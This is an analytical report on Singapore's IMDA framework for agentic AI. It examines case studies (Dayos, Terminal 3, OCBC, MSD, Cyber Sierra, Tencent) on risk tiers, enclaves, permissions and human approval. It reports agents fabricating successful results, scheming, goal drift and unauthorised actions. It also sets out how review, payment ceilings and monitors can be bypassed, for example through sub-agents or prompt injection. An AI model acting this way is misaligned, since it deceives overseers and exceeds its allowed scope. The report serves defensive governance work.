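The evidence is strongest for erroneous actions and compounding errors, which researchers have recorded across thousands of runs. Unauthorised and destructive actions also appear in those records, and in the real incidents of 2026 covered in a later section. Collusion is easy to produce in a simulation, but the table suggests it would be weaker in a market with many different sellers. IMDA gives plausible examples of sprawl, miscoordination and conflict, but no measurements. It doesn't estimate how common any of the risks are, so deployers have to set their own priorities.

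Reid and colleagues describe two further problems that IMDA's risk section leaves out. Agents built on the same model can share the same blind spots, and agents that discuss a question can lead one another to a wrong answer. In one of their examples, five fraud-detection agents all miss the same scheme, and their agreement looks like confirmation. This matters because IMDA's advice includes using agents to monitor other agents.

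A more serious omission is the risk that an agent pursues goals its deployer did not set. IMDA's risk section covers agents that misread the user's intent or drift from a plan, but not agents that deceive. Reid and colleagues also largely set deception aside, because they judged in 2025 that most risk to organisations came from unreliable models. However, they advised readers to follow research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own aims.

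Some newer studies describe agent behaviour that falls between honest mistakes and scheming. Rahman and colleagues found that agents fabricated a successful result in some runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats goal drift as a separate problem from declining accuracy. It attributes drift partly to the compression of an agent's earlier context to save space. In the retailer's case, the compressed version might keep "resolve complaints quickly" and lose "ask before paying more than S$100". None of this shows that agents have lasting aims of their own, but a fabricated result does not clearly fit any of IMDA's five outcomes.

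A retailer that relies on an AI agent's own reports to find mistakes will miss any that the agent falsely reports as successes. In its advice on human oversight, IMDA warns that an agent's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. A refund limit per order avoids this problem because the payment software enforces it regardless of why the agent requested the money.

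## How Dayos decided which IT tasks its agent may do

Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells business automation software, replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an AI agent. Helpdesk requests, known as tickets, range from forgotten passwords to changes in live software, so Dayos had to decide which ones the agent could handle alone. IMDA uses the case to illustrate the framework's first dimension, assessing and bounding the risks upfront.

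### The ten risk factors

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood, and asks deployers to weigh it against the benefits. It adds that some tasks may be better left to software that follows fixed rules. The table lists IMDA's ten risk factors, with invented helpdesk examples.

| Affects | Factor | Risk is higher when | Helpdesk example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
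| Impact | Domain and use case | The work tolerates few errors, or important processes depend on it | The agent edits the company's accounts |
| Impact | Sensitive data | The agent can see private data, especially if it remembers it between sessions | It reads a ticket that mentions sick leave |
| Impact | External systems | The agent can leak data to outside systems or overload them | It sends error logs to a software supplier |
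| Impact | Scope of actions | The agent can change data or has many tools | It can create accounts as well as look them up |
| Impact | Reversibility | Changes are hard to undo | It deletes an account and its files |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | The agent chooses its own steps | Its instructions are to "fix the problem" |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | The task needs many steps or much analysis | It has to find out why two systems stopped exchanging data |
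| Likelihood | External systems | The agent reads untrusted material | It opens an email forwarded from outside |
| Likelihood | Outside provider | The deployer can't fully see or control the agent | The supplier keeps the logs |
| Likelihood | System complexity | Several agents interact | One agent sorts tickets and others solve them |

External systems appear twice because the agent can do damage through a connection to one, and an attacker can use the same connection to reach the agent.

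### Three questions and three tiers

Dayos built the agent on its own product, Hero, which automates work in business software such as Oracle and Workday. The agent reads every ticket, assesses how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to place each type in one of three tiers.

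| Tier | Share of tickets | Dayos's assessment | Examples | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolve the ticket without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Changes to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
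| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Releases of live software, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

In Tier 1, the employee who raised the ticket confirms or objects to each action the agent proposes, until the ticket is closed. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer checks a sample of these records "biweekly".

In Tier 2, the agent might investigate why the payroll system has stopped sending figures to the accounting system. It checks the logs, queries both systems, identifies a probable cause and writes a summary with a proposed fix. Dayos says it will reconsider some Tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in practice.

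Severity and reversibility come from the impact side of IMDA's list. The question about human review is not among the ten factors, though PDPC's 2020 framework included a similar one. None of the three questions covers how likely the agent is to make a mistake. Difficulty probably affects the tier indirectly, since Tier 2 tickets need more diagnosis. But a minor, reversible type of ticket would still end up in Tier 1 even if the agent often handled it badly. Dayos does not give the scores or its rule for combining them.

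Dayos reports that replacing its old system, ServiceNow, took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. It does not say how much it cost to build and run the agent, or how much time engineers spend on approvals.

The share of work the agent does alone is also unclear. According to the framework, the agent fully automates Tier 1, which is 60% of all tickets. In a June press release, Dayos (2026) instead said that the agent autonomously resolved "60% of Tier 1 tickets", which would be 36% of all tickets. The discrepancy may just be due to loose wording.

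### Whether Tier 1 is really reversible

Dayos argues that light checks are enough for Tier 1 because every action there is reversible, so errors can't do lasting damage. That is doubtful for access requests. If an employee asks for access to a shared finance folder, the agent might grant it without detecting that the folder also contains everyone's salaries. An engineer can withdraw the access later, but the employee may already have read or copied the salaries.

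*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly reversing an agent's action. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the undo must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen or acted on the changed state. Withdrawing access to the finance folder can meet the first two conditions but not the third, if "outside party" includes an employee who should never have had access.

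The Tier 1 checks are poorly suited to catching this mistake. The person who confirms the agent's proposal is the one who asked for the access, and has little reason to object to getting too much. The audit comes later and covers only a sample. It is "biweekly", and if that means every two weeks rather than twice a week, the folder could stay open for two weeks even if the reviewer picks that ticket.

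Password resets can do serious harm too. Hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to their own email addresses, which let them reset the passwords, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*. This Week in Security reported that Meta notified at least 20,225 people and that the hackers could have read their direct messages. Returning an account to its owner doesn't make those messages private again. Dayos's agent handles internal requests rather than the public's, so the risk is lower. But the harm from a wrong reset depends on whose account it is and how the helpdesk checks who is asking, and Dayos describes neither.

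The boundary between the tiers is also unclear. Granting an access request usually means changing someone's permissions, yet access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes are in Tier 3. Dayos may mean routine access to standard software in Tier 1 and administrator rights in Tier 3. The distinction matters because the agent classifies the tickets itself. In a press release two days after Version 1.5 came out, Dayos (2026) said that controls on Hero's tools block unauthorised calls regardless of the agent's reasoning. Such controls would limit the harm from a misclassified ticket only if the access tool itself blocked access to sensitive folders.

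Other people might well have sorted the tickets differently. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that rates how reversible the actions of 536 agent tools are. Sufi then re-rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the registry on 75. He rated 67 as harder to reverse than the registry did, and six as easier. An AI-assisted review by one co-author can't settle which ratings are right, but it suggests that calling an action "fully reversible" is a judgement that needs a second opinion.

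Changes also become harder to undo over time. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased the edits someone else had made since. Tier 2 changes to accounting categories could be hard to undo for the same reason, because staff may record a week of transactions under the new categories before anyone notices a mistake. This supports Dayos's decision to have an engineer approve these changes beforehand.

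### Set procedures and ways to stop an agent

After choosing a suitable task, a deployer can reduce the risk further by restricting the agent's access permissions, limiting how much it decides, and limiting how far a failure can spread. To limit what the agent decides, IMDA recommends set procedures like those that companies write for their staff.

For a password reset, the procedure might be to find the employee in the staff directory, send a code to the phone number listed there, check the code, and only then reset the password. If these steps are only in the agent's instructions, someone with a plausible story about a lost phone might persuade it to skip the code. IMDA considers it more robust to build the sequence into the workflow, so that the reset tool will not run until the code has matched. An employee who really has lost their phone must then wait for a person to help. A fixed procedure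 is less suited to diagnosing a failed connection, since each step depends on the result of the last. Dayos lets the agent choose those diagnostic steps but not carry out the fix.

IMDA advises deployers to limit how far a failure can spread by preparing ways to take an agent offline and by running risky work, such as executing code, in a sealed-off environment. It also suggests separating agents by function, such as IT helpdesk and HR. This would be useful with a product like Hero, which can work across IT, accounting, HR and procurement.

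IMDA advises matching the response to the severity of the alert. A minor anomaly can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require halting the agent until a person has looked at it. A catastrophic failure may call for shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback. For instance, if the helpdesk agent reset 200 passwords in a minute, monitoring software could automatically suspend its login. That would prevent further resets, but staff would still have to deal with the 200 already made.

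A fallback would also need enough engineers to do the agent's work. Dayos's engineers now handle or approve about 40% of tickets. If the agent went offline, they would have to handle all of them, two and a half times as many, without the old ServiceNow system. Dayos does not describe a fallback.

### How OCBC and MSD set their limits

OCBC, a Singaporean bank, avoids many of these problems by not letting its agents make decisions. Its private banking arm, Bank of Singapore, has to establish where its clients' money came from. Agents read tax filings, company reports and property records, then draft a memo on the source of the client's wealth. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and runs only when a predefined workflow triggers it. People review the work at critical points and approve the final memo.

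Bank of Singapore (2025) says the tool cut the time to write a report from ten days to one hour. It also claims greater accuracy but gives no error rate. Client managers refine each draft before internal review teams assess it. A wrong draft is easy to correct until someone relies on it, so the main remaining risk is that reviewers trust it too much. Managers used to go through hundreds of pages themselves. If they start from a polished draft instead, they may not notice that it leaves out a company the client owns.

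The limit on starting work is unclear. The framework's account of the case rules out "self-initiation of actions", but OCBC (2026) said in July that the agent "independently initiates and coordinates tasks", including prompting follow-ups when information is missing. Both can be true if a workflow starts the agent and the agent then starts smaller tasks within that workflow. A company copying OCBC's limit would need to know whether its own agents may start workflows or only tasks within them.

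MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses agents for work such as drafting clinical trial protocols. It sorts its agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what they may do, what data they use and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a light review. Those at the middle levels need an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's technical architects, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels until that software is in place.

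Giving each agent a single level is probably more practical for a large company than scoring every type of task, but it is less precise. A single level combines an agent's action-space with its autonomy, which IMDA treats separately. Dayos's method can let the same agent act freely on some tickets but not others.

By default, MSD also confines agents that come with software it buys to the vendor's own platform. For example, an agent in a document-management product could summarise files stored there but not update records in another company's clinical database. MSD does this because vendors test their agents within their own products, and actions across several platforms may not have had the same testing. As a result, employees must do some of the work between systems themselves.

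### The case studies as evidence

Dayos, OCBC and MSD describe their own systems. IMDA invites organisations to submit their experiences and publishes them as "practical examples of responsible deployment", so a company whose agent failed has little reason to take part. None of the three gives an error rate, and the only improvements over earlier methods that they quantify are in time and cost. Their accounts are good evidence that companies can build such limits and run a business with them, but weak evidence that the limits prevent harm.

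The example of CDL, a property company, includes more of an outside check, because another firm, Knovel, tested whether CDL's agents would reveal data to users who weren't allowed to see it. IMDA's framework describes the test method but not the results.

Dayos also has a commercial interest in its case. It used the May press release to advertise Hero and called the framework a "procurement checklist". It also said IMDA had defined what makes a system truly agentic, although IMDA acknowledges there is no agreed definition. Dayos is an approved vendor in an IMDA programme. It says qualifying customers can use the programme to recover 30% to 50% of the cost of AI projects from the government.

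Outside commentary has added little scrutiny. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a law firm's summary, repeats Dayos's tiers without criticism and calls the cases "successful real-world implementations". One of the firm's partners contributed to Version 1.5.

Dayos explains what its agent records, but says only that errors "can be corrected". Published accounts of agents often have similar gaps. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents, mostly research papers, and found that 37 clearly described monitoring records. Only four clearly described independent checks on the agent's work, and two described recovery from mistakes. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and the agents may have controls that the documents don't mention.

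### Deciding what risk to accept

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. IMDA states that some risk will always remain. It sets no threshold for how much is tolerable and leaves that decision to each organisation.

That decision requires the kind of figures the case studies lack. Suppose a helpdesk like Dayos's receives 1,000 tickets a month, and its agent handles 600 of them alone and gets 1% of those, or six, wrong. If a reviewer checks a random tenth of the agent's tickets, the chance of seeing at least one mistake is about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). A clean audit would therefore be weak evidence that the agent had made no mistakes.

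Whether six mistakes are tolerable depends on which tickets they affect. Locking six employees out for a morning is a nuisance, but letting one employee read everyone's salaries is a data breach. A company copying Dayos's tiers could accept the risk of lockouts and reduce the risk of a breach by moving requests for sensitive folders to Tier 2, where an engineer would see them before the agent gave anyone access.

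## How Terminal 3 limits what its payroll agent can pay and see

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells technology for processing private data, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. The work includes calculating salaries and mandatory contributions, validating expense claims, cross-checking account details and paying the staff. Dayos limited its helpdesk agent mainly by choosing which tickets it could handle, but that approach is less useful for payroll because every run uses personal data and ends in a large payment. IMDA presents the case under the framework's third dimension, technical controls and processes.

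### One pay cycle, step by step

1. The human resources director signs an authorisation for one pay cycle. It is a digital document with a cryptographic signature, so software can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the bank transfer. The ceiling is the total of base salaries plus a buffer.
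2. Terminal 3 keeps identity numbers, salaries and bank details in a secure hardware enclave, an isolated part of a processor. Neither the operating system nor the machine's operator can see the data inside, according to Chainlink's *Trusted Execution Environments (TEEs) in Blockchain*. The agent receives only a reference code for each employee and general reasons for any problem, such as "claim over limit".
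3. Every action the agent requests goes through the enclave, which compares it with the signed limits. The enclave blocks anything outside them before it takes effect.
4. The system records each step, including blocked requests, in a tamper-evident log. In logs of this kind, each entry typically contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so a later change to any entry is detectable.

The agent never receives the salaries, so the arithmetic has to happen inside the enclave. The agent mostly starts the right steps and deals with exceptions.

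*Building a Confidential AI Agent on Terminal 3*, a developer's walkthrough by Kotra, shows the same design on a smaller scale. A program in the enclave holds the secret key to a weather service and may contact only that service's address. The agent can call the program but can't read the key, so, as Kotra points out, an attacker who took over the agent wouldn't get the key either. With payroll, the attacker could still move money by calling the program, so the signed limits matter as much as the key's secrecy.

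### What the ceiling catches

If base salaries come to S$500,000 and the director allows a 5% buffer, the ceiling is S$525,000. The enclave blocks a transfer request for S$600,000, whatever reasoning led the agent to make it. But if the correct total is S$500,000 and the agent requests S$520,000, the S$20,000 overpayment passes this check.

Whether another check would catch the overpayment depends on its cause:

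- Expense claims: a single false claim for S$20,000 would probably exceed the signed limit. Forty false claims for S$500 might not.
- Contributions: if the agent used the wrong rate, the enclave could detect the mismatch with the rate in the authorisation.
- Former employees: the enclave would block a payment to someone who had left, provided the director had removed that person from the list of permitted records.
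- Wrong salary records: if someone typed S$25,000 instead of S$5,000 into an employee's record, the calculation would be correct for the wrong salary. The ceiling would rise too if the director worked it out from the same records.

Comparing each person's pay with the previous month's would catch the typing error. An employee who reviewed the largest changes before the transfer might also catch it. The director signs before the agent has calculated anything, and IMDA's account of Terminal 3 mentions no human approval of the final transfer, although IMDA includes payments among its examples of irreversible actions.

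A ceiling on the total also can't detect money going to the wrong people. If the agent overpays one employee by S$20,000 and underpays others by a combined S$20,000, the total doesn't change. The check on account details might not help either, because every account could be genuine.

A smaller buffer would catch more errors but also block more correct payrolls. With a 1% buffer, the S$505,000 ceiling would stop the S$520,000 transfer, but also a correct payroll that included S$8,000 of travel expenses. If that happened most months, the director might start raising the ceiling without checking closely why the payroll had exceeded it.

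### When the same payment goes out twice

A transfer can be within its limit and still be unauthorised. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of ways to restrict agents, explain that a valid credential does not show whether an earlier attempt succeeded. Suppose the payroll agent sends the correct S$500,000, but the bank's confirmation never arrives, so the agent sends the payment again. Each transfer is below the S$525,000 limit, but together they pay out S$1 million.

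The usual remedy is to give the payment an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so that the bank can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang warn that this is less reliable with agents, because an agent may change its plan after a failure instead of repeating the request. It might split the payroll into two transfers, and neither would match the original identifier.

A safer design counts the first S$500,000 as spent until the bank confirms otherwise. That leaves only S$25,000 under the ceiling, so the enclave would block the second attempt however the agent divided it. IMDA says the ceiling applies to a single consolidated transfer, but doesn't say whether Terminal 3 also counts earlier transfers in the same cycle.

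### How well the enclave protects the data

Terminal 3 claims that keeping personal data away from the agent eliminates the risk of a leak "by design". Withholding the data is a strong defence against prompt injection, because text hidden in an expense receipt can't make the agent reveal a salary it never received. The agent could still reveal the little it does know, for instance that a particular reference code had a claim rejected.

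The protection also depends on the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes two attacks that researchers disclosed in autumn 2025. In one, they used less than $1,000 of equipment and under 45 minutes to obtain a key that let them forge proof of a genuine Intel enclave. The other extended the attack to Intel TDX, the technology that Kotra used on Terminal 3's platform. Such attacks require physical access to a machine, so an attacker could not carry one out through a malicious expense claim, but they are a reason to ask who hosts the servers.

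Terminal 3, like Dayos, sells the safeguards it describes. It sponsored a conference session, Point Zero Forum's *Managing Enterprise Risk After OpenClaw*, on agents that handle payment data without exposing it. In its account, IMDA does not report how many requests the enclave has blocked or how many payroll errors got through.

### Structural, prompt-layer and model-based controls

The ceiling and the enclave are structural controls, built into the system. If the ceiling were only an instruction in the prompt, such as "never transfer more than S$525,000", the model might follow it for years and then fail to follow it during a long task. IMDA adds that different users tend to write such instructions differently, whereas a limit in the system applies to everyone in the same way.

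IMDA prefers structural controls most strongly for higher-risk actions. If an agent should not use a tool, the deployer should block the tool instead of telling the agent to avoid it. If the agent only needs to look something up, the tool should be read-only. If a deployer must rely on a weaker control, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

Model-based controls use an AI model to assess what an agent receives or produces. They are the exception, used for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules. A fixed rule can reject a claim above S$500, but it can't easily assess whether "team-building equipment" is a reasonable description of a games console. A model can, though it will sometimes be wrong. Using both makes sense here because the fixed limit caps the loss when the model misses a false claim.

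IMDA offers sample controls for four parts of an agent system. The payroll examples in the table are invented.

| Part | Sample controls | Payroll example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Prompt the agent to check its plan against the instructions and to ask about anything unclear; log the plan | The agent asks whether a bonus belongs in this month's pay |
| Tools | Require strict input formats; give each agent only the tools it needs; avoid write access to sensitive databases; let users type passwords themselves | The agent can read attendance records but not edit them |
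| Protocols | Use standard protocols; allow only trusted MCP servers; run code in a sandbox | The agent can connect to the bank's server but not to one it finds online |
| Messages between agents | Use fixed formats instead of free text; limit shared memory | The expenses agent sends a claim number and an amount, not a paragraph |

MCP connects an agent to its tools. Because it sits between the agent and the company's systems, IMDA suggests also using it to filter out sensitive data and log every exchange. This works only for traffic that passes through MCP, and an agent that can also use a browser or run commands may reach the same systems without it.

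A list of trusted servers can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang note that a tool could start forwarding data to an outside service while keeping the same name and inputs. A company should therefore approve a particular version of a server and review the server again when it changes.

Fixed message formats make it harder for hidden instructions to pass from one agent to another, but even a one-word message can do harm. If the payroll agent asks another agent whether finance has approved a payment, an unauthorized "yes" would still fit the format. As Zhou and Zhang argue, the system also needs to check whether the source of the answer has the authority to give it.

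### How Cyber Sierra checks its agent's answers

Cyber Sierra, a Singaporean company, relies more on model-based controls because its agent produces text instead of payments. The agent, TracyAI, fills in security questionnaires, which often contain hundreds of repetitive questions about topics like data protection and access controls. It searches past questionnaires, company policies and a folder of evidence, then drafts the answers. According to IMDA, it reduced the time a task took at a large financial institution in Hong Kong from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

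Each draft goes through two checks. In one, a language model judges whether the answer addresses the question, fits the evidence and avoids unsupported claims. The other uses numerical scores, including faithfulness, which is typically the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. An answer with four of its five claims supported would score 0.8. If the agent can't pass both checks within three attempts, the system stops the run.

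Both checks could be wrong in the same way, because software for calculating faithfulness usually has a language model identify the claims and compare them with the documents.

Both checks also depend on the agent finding the right documents. Suppose a questionnaire asks how often a company tests its backups. An expired policy says once a year, and the current one says every three months. If the agent retrieves the expired policy and answers "once a year", the answer is faithful to its source and could pass both.

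Cyber Sierra encountered this problem early in development, when the agent used expired documents and old questionnaires based on them. The company organised the documents into a graph of how they relate to one another and added details such as version and expiry date, rather than writing another prompt. Fixed rules now keep the expired policy out by selecting only current, relevant documents before the agent writes anything. The model-based checks remain useful for judging the wording.

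### How Stability Solutions protects an agent that talks to outsiders

Stability Solutions, a blockchain company based in the US and Singapore, runs 26 internal agents in a system called L3. The agents write code, monitor the network, archive information and send staff a daily briefing. The company's approach is close to the opposite of least privilege, because it gives L3 as much information as possible so that the system can coordinate teams. For example, L3 can warn engineers that a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign.

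The company was more cautious with Howard, its first agent for outsiders, which answers questions about L3 and the company. Howard has its own memory, with information that L3's agents select for it. Employees read outsiders' messages before Howard receives them and remove attacks or attempts to extract secrets. Howard also works under written instructions about what not to disclose.

The separate memory is probably the strongest of these controls because Howard can't reveal what it doesn't have. Terminal 3's enclave works for the same reason, but Terminal 3 fixed in advance which types of data the agent would never see, while Stability relies on its agents' judgement. If L3 wrongly includes a trade secret, an innocent question could lead Howard to reveal it, and an employee who read only the question would have no reason to block it. Having someone read Howard's answers would cover that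 case.

Reading every message also limits how many people Howard can serve. Stability expects to drop this control as Howard becomes safer and more reliable. IMDA doesn't describe how the company will decide that Howard is ready. Stability could reasonably base the decision on a record of how many harmful messages employees removed and how Howard responded to the same messages in a test.

### Whose authority an agent has

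Permissions are useful only if the software can identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity, tied to someone accountable. A central register should list every agent and its permissions, so the company can remove those it no longer needs.

By default, permissions should last for a limited time or a single session, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. People also may not give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a director who may approve at most S$550,000 could not sign a ceiling of S$600,000.

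Software can drop limits when it turns them into a credential. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system converts this into a general permission to send email, which the mail service correctly accepts. The payroll equivalent would be a credential that allows the agent to "make payments" with no ceiling. Terminal 3 avoids this by putting the ceiling in the credential and checking it before the request leaves the enclave.

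Current identity systems mostly assume one user with fixed permissions. Suppose a company's payroll agent answers questions from a team manager, who may see only the team's salaries, and from the finance chief, who may see everyone's. If the agent has a single identity with access to all salaries, the manager could use it to look up anyone's pay, but if it has only the manager's access, it is of little use to the finance chief.

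The company can solve part of this by checking each database request against the permissions of the person asking. But the agent may still have the finance chief's salary results in memory when the manager asks a question an hour later, and it can answer from memory without making a new request for the company to check.

Sub-agents could let an agent exceed its payment limit. Suppose the payroll agent creates one sub-agent for staff in Singapore and another for staff in Hong Kong. If it gives each a copy of its own credential, each can transfer S$525,000, for a total of S$1.05 million. Splitting the limit into fixed shares would prevent this, but one sub-agent might run out while the other had money to spare. Zhou and Zhang instead suggest a shared record in which each agent reserves an amount before paying, so that two agents can't use the same part of the limit.

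Cancelling permission is also harder with sub-agents, because the cancellation has to reach every one of them. Even then, it can't by itself stop a transfer the bank is already processing. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on delegation among agents, argues that traditional consent tokens, like those that let an app read a user's calendar, can't express such changing chains of permission.

The difficulties grow when agents deal with other organisations. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, expects agents to work in groups and often exist only briefly. Companies would then have to issue and cancel credentials frequently, which may be difficult if an outside body has to approve each one. *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026), a post on GLEIF's blog, argues that the law already assigns responsibility well enough, but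 that there is no fast way to prove which organisation is behind an agent and who authorised it. GLEIF has an interest in that conclusion because its identifiers could supply part of the proof.

Some products are starting to fill these gaps. IMDA points to work on integrating MCP with OAuth 2.1, an established standard for granting software access to accounts. In June 2026 the identity company Okta released an early version of a feature that identifies agents when they hand work to one another, according to its *New AI release highlights*.

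## How Tencent and GovTech supervise coding assistants

Coding assistants act so often that human approval is hard to apply. To fix one bug in an online shop's refund page, an agent might read forty files, edit three, run the tests several times and download a software package, and a developer could be asked to approve every step. Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, and GovTech, which builds Singapore's digital government services, both give their engineers such agents. IMDA uses Tencent's case to show when a person should approve an agent's action, and GovTech's to show how to release agents gradually.

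### When the agent has to ask

IMDA recommends checkpoints in four kinds of case. The examples below imagine an agent at work on the refund page.

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that could make the organisation liable: the agent wants to correct customers' stored bank details.
- Irreversible actions: it wants to delete old refund records permanently.
- Atypical behaviour: it tries to open the payroll database, which has nothing to do with refunds.
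- Cases the user defines: the developer wants to approve every new software package.

A deployer can list high-stakes and irreversible actions in advance. Atypical behaviour is harder to detect, because the software has to compare it with what the agent normally does.

Tencent's agent, CodeBuddy, can plan, write, test and release code. Its default permissions depend on the type of action.

| Action | Default | How long an approval lasts |
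| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading files and listing folders | No approval | Not applicable |
| Editing files | Approval | One session |
| Running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) | Approval | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Making network requests | Approval | Not stated |
| Using outside tools through MCP | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check on each new server | Depends on the rule |

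Letting the agent read freely removes a large share of the approval requests, but an agent can expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the code it writes (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). In CodeBuddy, developers approve network requests, which gives them a second chance to stop a password from leaving the company.

Approvals for shell commands outlast approvals for edits, which is odd because a shell command can do more damage. The reason is probably convenience, since developers run the same few commands all day. CodeBuddy partly compensates by checking even approved commands for anything suspicious. In IMDA's example, a developer has approved a command that downloads a page of documentation. A later version downloads the same page but also writes an unexpected file, so CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

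IMDA does not explain how CodeBuddy recognises a suspicious command. A check based only on the command's wording would miss some. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. The wording of the command is the same whatever the script contains.

### How to put the request

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear and stating the risk, instead of showing the reviewer long logs. The type of response should also suit the request. A reviewer can simply approve or reject database access, but editing may work better for a plan. For high-risk actions, the deployer can require a written reason before the reviewer approves or rejects.

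CodeBuddy adds a plain-language explanation to complex commands. In Tencent's example, a line of database code comes with an explanation that the agent will make a compressed backup, save it under today's date and leave the original database unchanged. This helps anyone who can't read the command. In the study of mishandled files, uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 reports.

The explanation in this example could also mislead. It describes the backup as a "read-only operation", which is true of the original database, but the command also creates a second copy of all the data. If the data includes customers' addresses, they could now leak from either copy, and a developer who reads only the explanation might not realize this.

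The agent writes the explanation itself, and if it has misunderstood a command, it will probably explain it wrongly too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to reduce this problem. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a separate model can approve or block the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from that model's input so that it can't sway the model towards a bad decision. A deployer could similarly generate explanations for human reviewers from the command alone.

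### Why reviewers stop looking

Automation bias (trusting the agent too much) and alert fatigue (losing attention after too many requests) both weaken human review. Training reviewers to be sceptical won't fix alert fatigue, because even a reviewer who distrusts the agent can lose attention.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. A deployer that requires written reasons should require them for approvals as well as rejections, as IMDA suggests, because otherwise approving takes less work than rejecting.

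Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits and can't establish causes, but it suggests that IMDA's advice to train reviewers and choose people with the right expertise won't be enough.

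User-defined checkpoints may also protect people less than they expect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading the user's bank transactions.

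| Who decided | Average number of requests | Extra actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant, for every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 10 | 54% |
| Rules the participant set beforehand, such as "never delete" | 11 | 40% |

Participants who set their own rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Why they approved more than the other groups is unclear, and Yan also added participants to the rule-setting group after the initial random assignment. Some approvals were hardly mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call lowers that group's approval rate for extra actions from 40% to 32%.

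Tencent lets each user or organisation set a project's default permissions, so a prototype can have looser permissions than a system with customer data. This is sensible if people set permissions according to risk. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between types of work explained only 2.1%. An organisation would do well to set minimum restrictions that individual developers can't loosen.

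It is debatable how much of this applies to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed about 13 experiments, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other participants were paid online workers with little reason to be careful.

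### What override rates and response times can show

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that weak review can continue for a long time before it causes a visible failure. IMDA's two indicators are meant to reveal it sooner. A low override rate (the share of actions that reviewers reject or modify) may mean that reviewers approve everything, and very quick responses may mean that they aren't reading what they review.

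Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests in a month and 10 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 10, so their override rate is 1%, compared with 0% for a reviewer who approves everything. A reviewer who rejects 10 requests at random also has a rate of 1%, but has about a 90% chance of missing every harmful one. The deployer doesn't know that 10 requests were harmful. If the agent improves and makes only one harmful request the next month, the perfect reviewer's rate drops to 0.1%.

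Real acceptance rates are just as ambiguous. Anthropic once reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% for August 2026. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have improved, and the acceptance rate doesn't show which.

The override rate also leaves out people who have turned off approval requests. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. IMDA also suggests looking for unusual reviewers, but if most of a team approves everything, this would single out the careful ones.

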